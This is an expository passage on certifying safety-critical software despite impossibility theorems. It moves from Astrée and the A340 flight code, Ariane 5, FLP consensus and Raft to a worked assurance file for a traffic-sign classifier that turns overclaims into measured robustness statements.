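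In 2001, Patrick Cousot and colleagues began to develop Astrée, a program that checks control software for errors such as division by zero. It calculates a range that is certain to contain every value a variable can take. If x lies between 0 and 100, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 101, so dividing by x + 1 is safe. If the software instead computes z = x − x and divides by z + 1, simple ranges put z between −100 and 100. The checker then raises a false alarm that z + 1 could be zero, even though z is always zero. Interval bounds on neural networks can produce false alarms for the same reason.

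Such a checker is compatible with Rice's theorem because it doesn't have to give a correct yes or no for every program. A program that passes has no errors of the specified kinds, but an alarm may be false. Cousot and colleagues reduced the false alarms by designing Astrée for one family of programs, which run in a regular cycle and avoid features that are hard to analyse, such as functions that call themselves. On one program from this family, their improvements cut false alarms from about 1,200 to 11. In November 2003, Astrée analysed 132,000 lines of the Airbus A340's flight-control software in 80 minutes on an ordinary computer and proved that none of the specified errors could occur.

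The proof depended on assumptions about the outside world, such as the range of values a sensor can send and how long a flight can last. Such assumptions can stop being true, as happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its engineers reused software from Ariane 4, in which one number could never become too large for the memory reserved for it. On the faster Ariane 5 it did, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

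DO-333, a 2011 supplement to aviation's main software standard, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis if the method is sound. It does not need to require that the method settle every case, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible in general.

### Agreement between unreliable computers

Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved another impossibility result in 1985. Several computers each start with a 0 or a 1 and exchange messages. Those that keep working must all settle on the same value, and at least one computer must have started with it. Messages may take any length of time, so nobody can distinguish a slow computer from a crashed one. If even one computer may crash, no protocol without random choices can guarantee that the others ever reach a decision.

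The proof begins much like the two-point argument about learning. If five computers all start with 0, they must settle on 0, and if they all start with 1, they must settle on 1. We can get from the first start to the second by changing one computer's value at a time. If every start fixed the result in advance, the result would have to switch at some step, between two starts that differ in one computer's value. But if that computer crashes before sending a message, the other four have the same information in both cases and must settle on the same value. So at least one start leaves the result open. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson then show that unlucky delays can keep it open forever.

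They called for models with more realistic assumptions about timing, and for less demanding requirements, rather than concluding that agreement was impossible in practice. In 1988, Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer supplied both. They assumed that messages will eventually start to arrive within a fixed time, although nobody knows when. Under this assumption, computers can reach agreement as long as fewer than half of them crash.

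Raft, a protocol that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, works similarly, and many cloud services use it. The computers elect a leader and hold a new election if they haven't heard from it for a while. When the network is very slow, elections may fail and the system may stop making decisions, but it never lets two computers finalise conflicting decisions.

Random waiting times also help, because otherwise several computers start elections at the same moment and split the vote. In an experiment with five computers, recovery from a leader's crash took more than ten seconds when all of them waited the same amount of time. Varying the waits by five milliseconds cut the typical interruption to 0.29 seconds.

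### How far the precedents carry over

In both cases, engineers gave up the guarantee that the theorem rules out and looked for a slightly weaker one. The table compares these changes with methods for classifiers.

| Change | Flight software | Agreement over a network | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the claim | No crashes from certain errors, rather than correct flying | A decision once the network recovers, rather than always | Retrained versions agree on most signs, rather than all |
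| Restrict the class | Programs with a simple structure | Groups in which fewer than half the computers crash | Networks trained for verification, or with limited rates of change |
| Add an assumption | Known sensor ranges and flight times | Messages eventually arrive in time | Future signs come from the tested streets |
| Accept "unknown" | False alarms that an engineer must investigate | Periods without a decision | Verifiers that run out of time, and votes too close to call |

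The comparison supports the view that impossibility theorems need not stop certification. It also shows that classifiers are harder to certify, because nobody has defined a stop sign in terms of pixels as exactly as division by zero is defined. A verifier can only prove results about a substitute, such as the set of all changes to an image up to a stated size.

Accepting "unknown" as an answer is also a bigger problem for image classifiers than for the A340 program, on which Astrée eventually raised no alarms. For the larger changes to small photographs, the best certified accuracy is still around 40%, and an engineer can't investigate the other pictures by hand while the car is moving.

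The biggest difference is that Raft waits when messages arrive later than assumed, whereas a sign reader used on unfamiliar streets may keep giving wrong answers without warning. An assumption about data therefore needs monitoring in a way that Raft's timing assumption doesn't, and monitoring can detect only some of the ways streets may differ.

### An assurance file for the sign reader

Suppose a supplier retrains its sign reader every month and gives the carmaker an assurance file, a document of claims about the reader and the evidence for them. The supplier tests the current version on 3,000 photographs of signs, sampled at random from the roads where the cars will drive, and the reader classifies all of them correctly. A verifier then checks whether the reader's answers can change when every brightness value may shift by up to two steps on the usual 255-step scale. It proves that 1,920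 of the answers can't change, finds shifts that cause misclassification for 900, and runs out of time on the other 180.

The theorems affect four sentences in the supplier's first draft.

| First draft | Problem | Revised sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Retraining gives the same classifier in every city." | Except for very simple classes of classifier, no accurate learning rule can guarantee this with high probability. | "This file covers one version, identified by its parameter file. Each new version needs new tests." |
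| "Black-box tests prove that our training is stable." | They can establish very little unless the auditor has many times more data than one training run uses. | "Training averages many classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data. An auditor has checked the code and calculated how stable this makes the average." |
| "The reader made no errors in testing, so it is robust." | A network can have zero error and still be unstable on nearly half its data. | "The reader made no errors on 3,000 ordinary photographs. We report robustness separately." |
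| "Our verifier will settle every case within the time limit." | Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. | "The verifier proved robustness for 64% of the photographs, disproved it for 30% and left 6% undecided." |

The revised robustness figures are more informative than a single percentage. On these 3,000 photographs, the share of robust answers is between 64% and 70%. For all signs on the same roads, the share that the verifier would certify is between about 62% and 66%, at 95% confidence. A carmaker can use these figures to compare suppliers if all the suppliers use the same changes and time limit.

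The first draft's most dangerous sentences may be ones that no theorem addresses. The supplier has to remove "No sticker can fool the reader" because it hasn't tested any stickers, and a sticker can change brightness values by far more than the two steps that the verifier checked. If the supplier does test stickers, it should report the results for random stickers separately from the results for stickers found by deliberate search.

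"The reader is safe on European roads" is another such sentence. If the reader makes no errors on 3,000 signs, the supplier can claim, at 95% confidence, that it misclassifies fewer than one in 1,000 signs on the roads sampled. A car that passes 100 signs a day might still misread one every ten days. The file must therefore explain how the car would cope, perhaps by checking each reading against a map and slowing down when they differ. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans of this sort, and a carmaker would need them even without the stability theorems.

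Standards bodies could require every supplier that claims stability to specify whether it means the training procedure or the finished classifier. If it means the procedure, the evidence should include a code inspection or a design with proven stability. When verification leaves cases undecided, the supplier should report them as undecided instead of leaving them out or counting them as failures. These requirements need little new mathematics, and EASA's guidance and ISO/IEC 24029 already contain parts of them.

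Going further and requiring a robustness certificate for every answer would be a mistake. Suppliers could satisfy such a rule by certifying against perturbations too small to matter in practice. They might also choose networks with certified training, which are easier to verify but usually less accurate on ordinary signs. A carmaker might accept some loss of accuracy where attacks are a serious threat, but for most signs on most days, ordinary errors would matter more.
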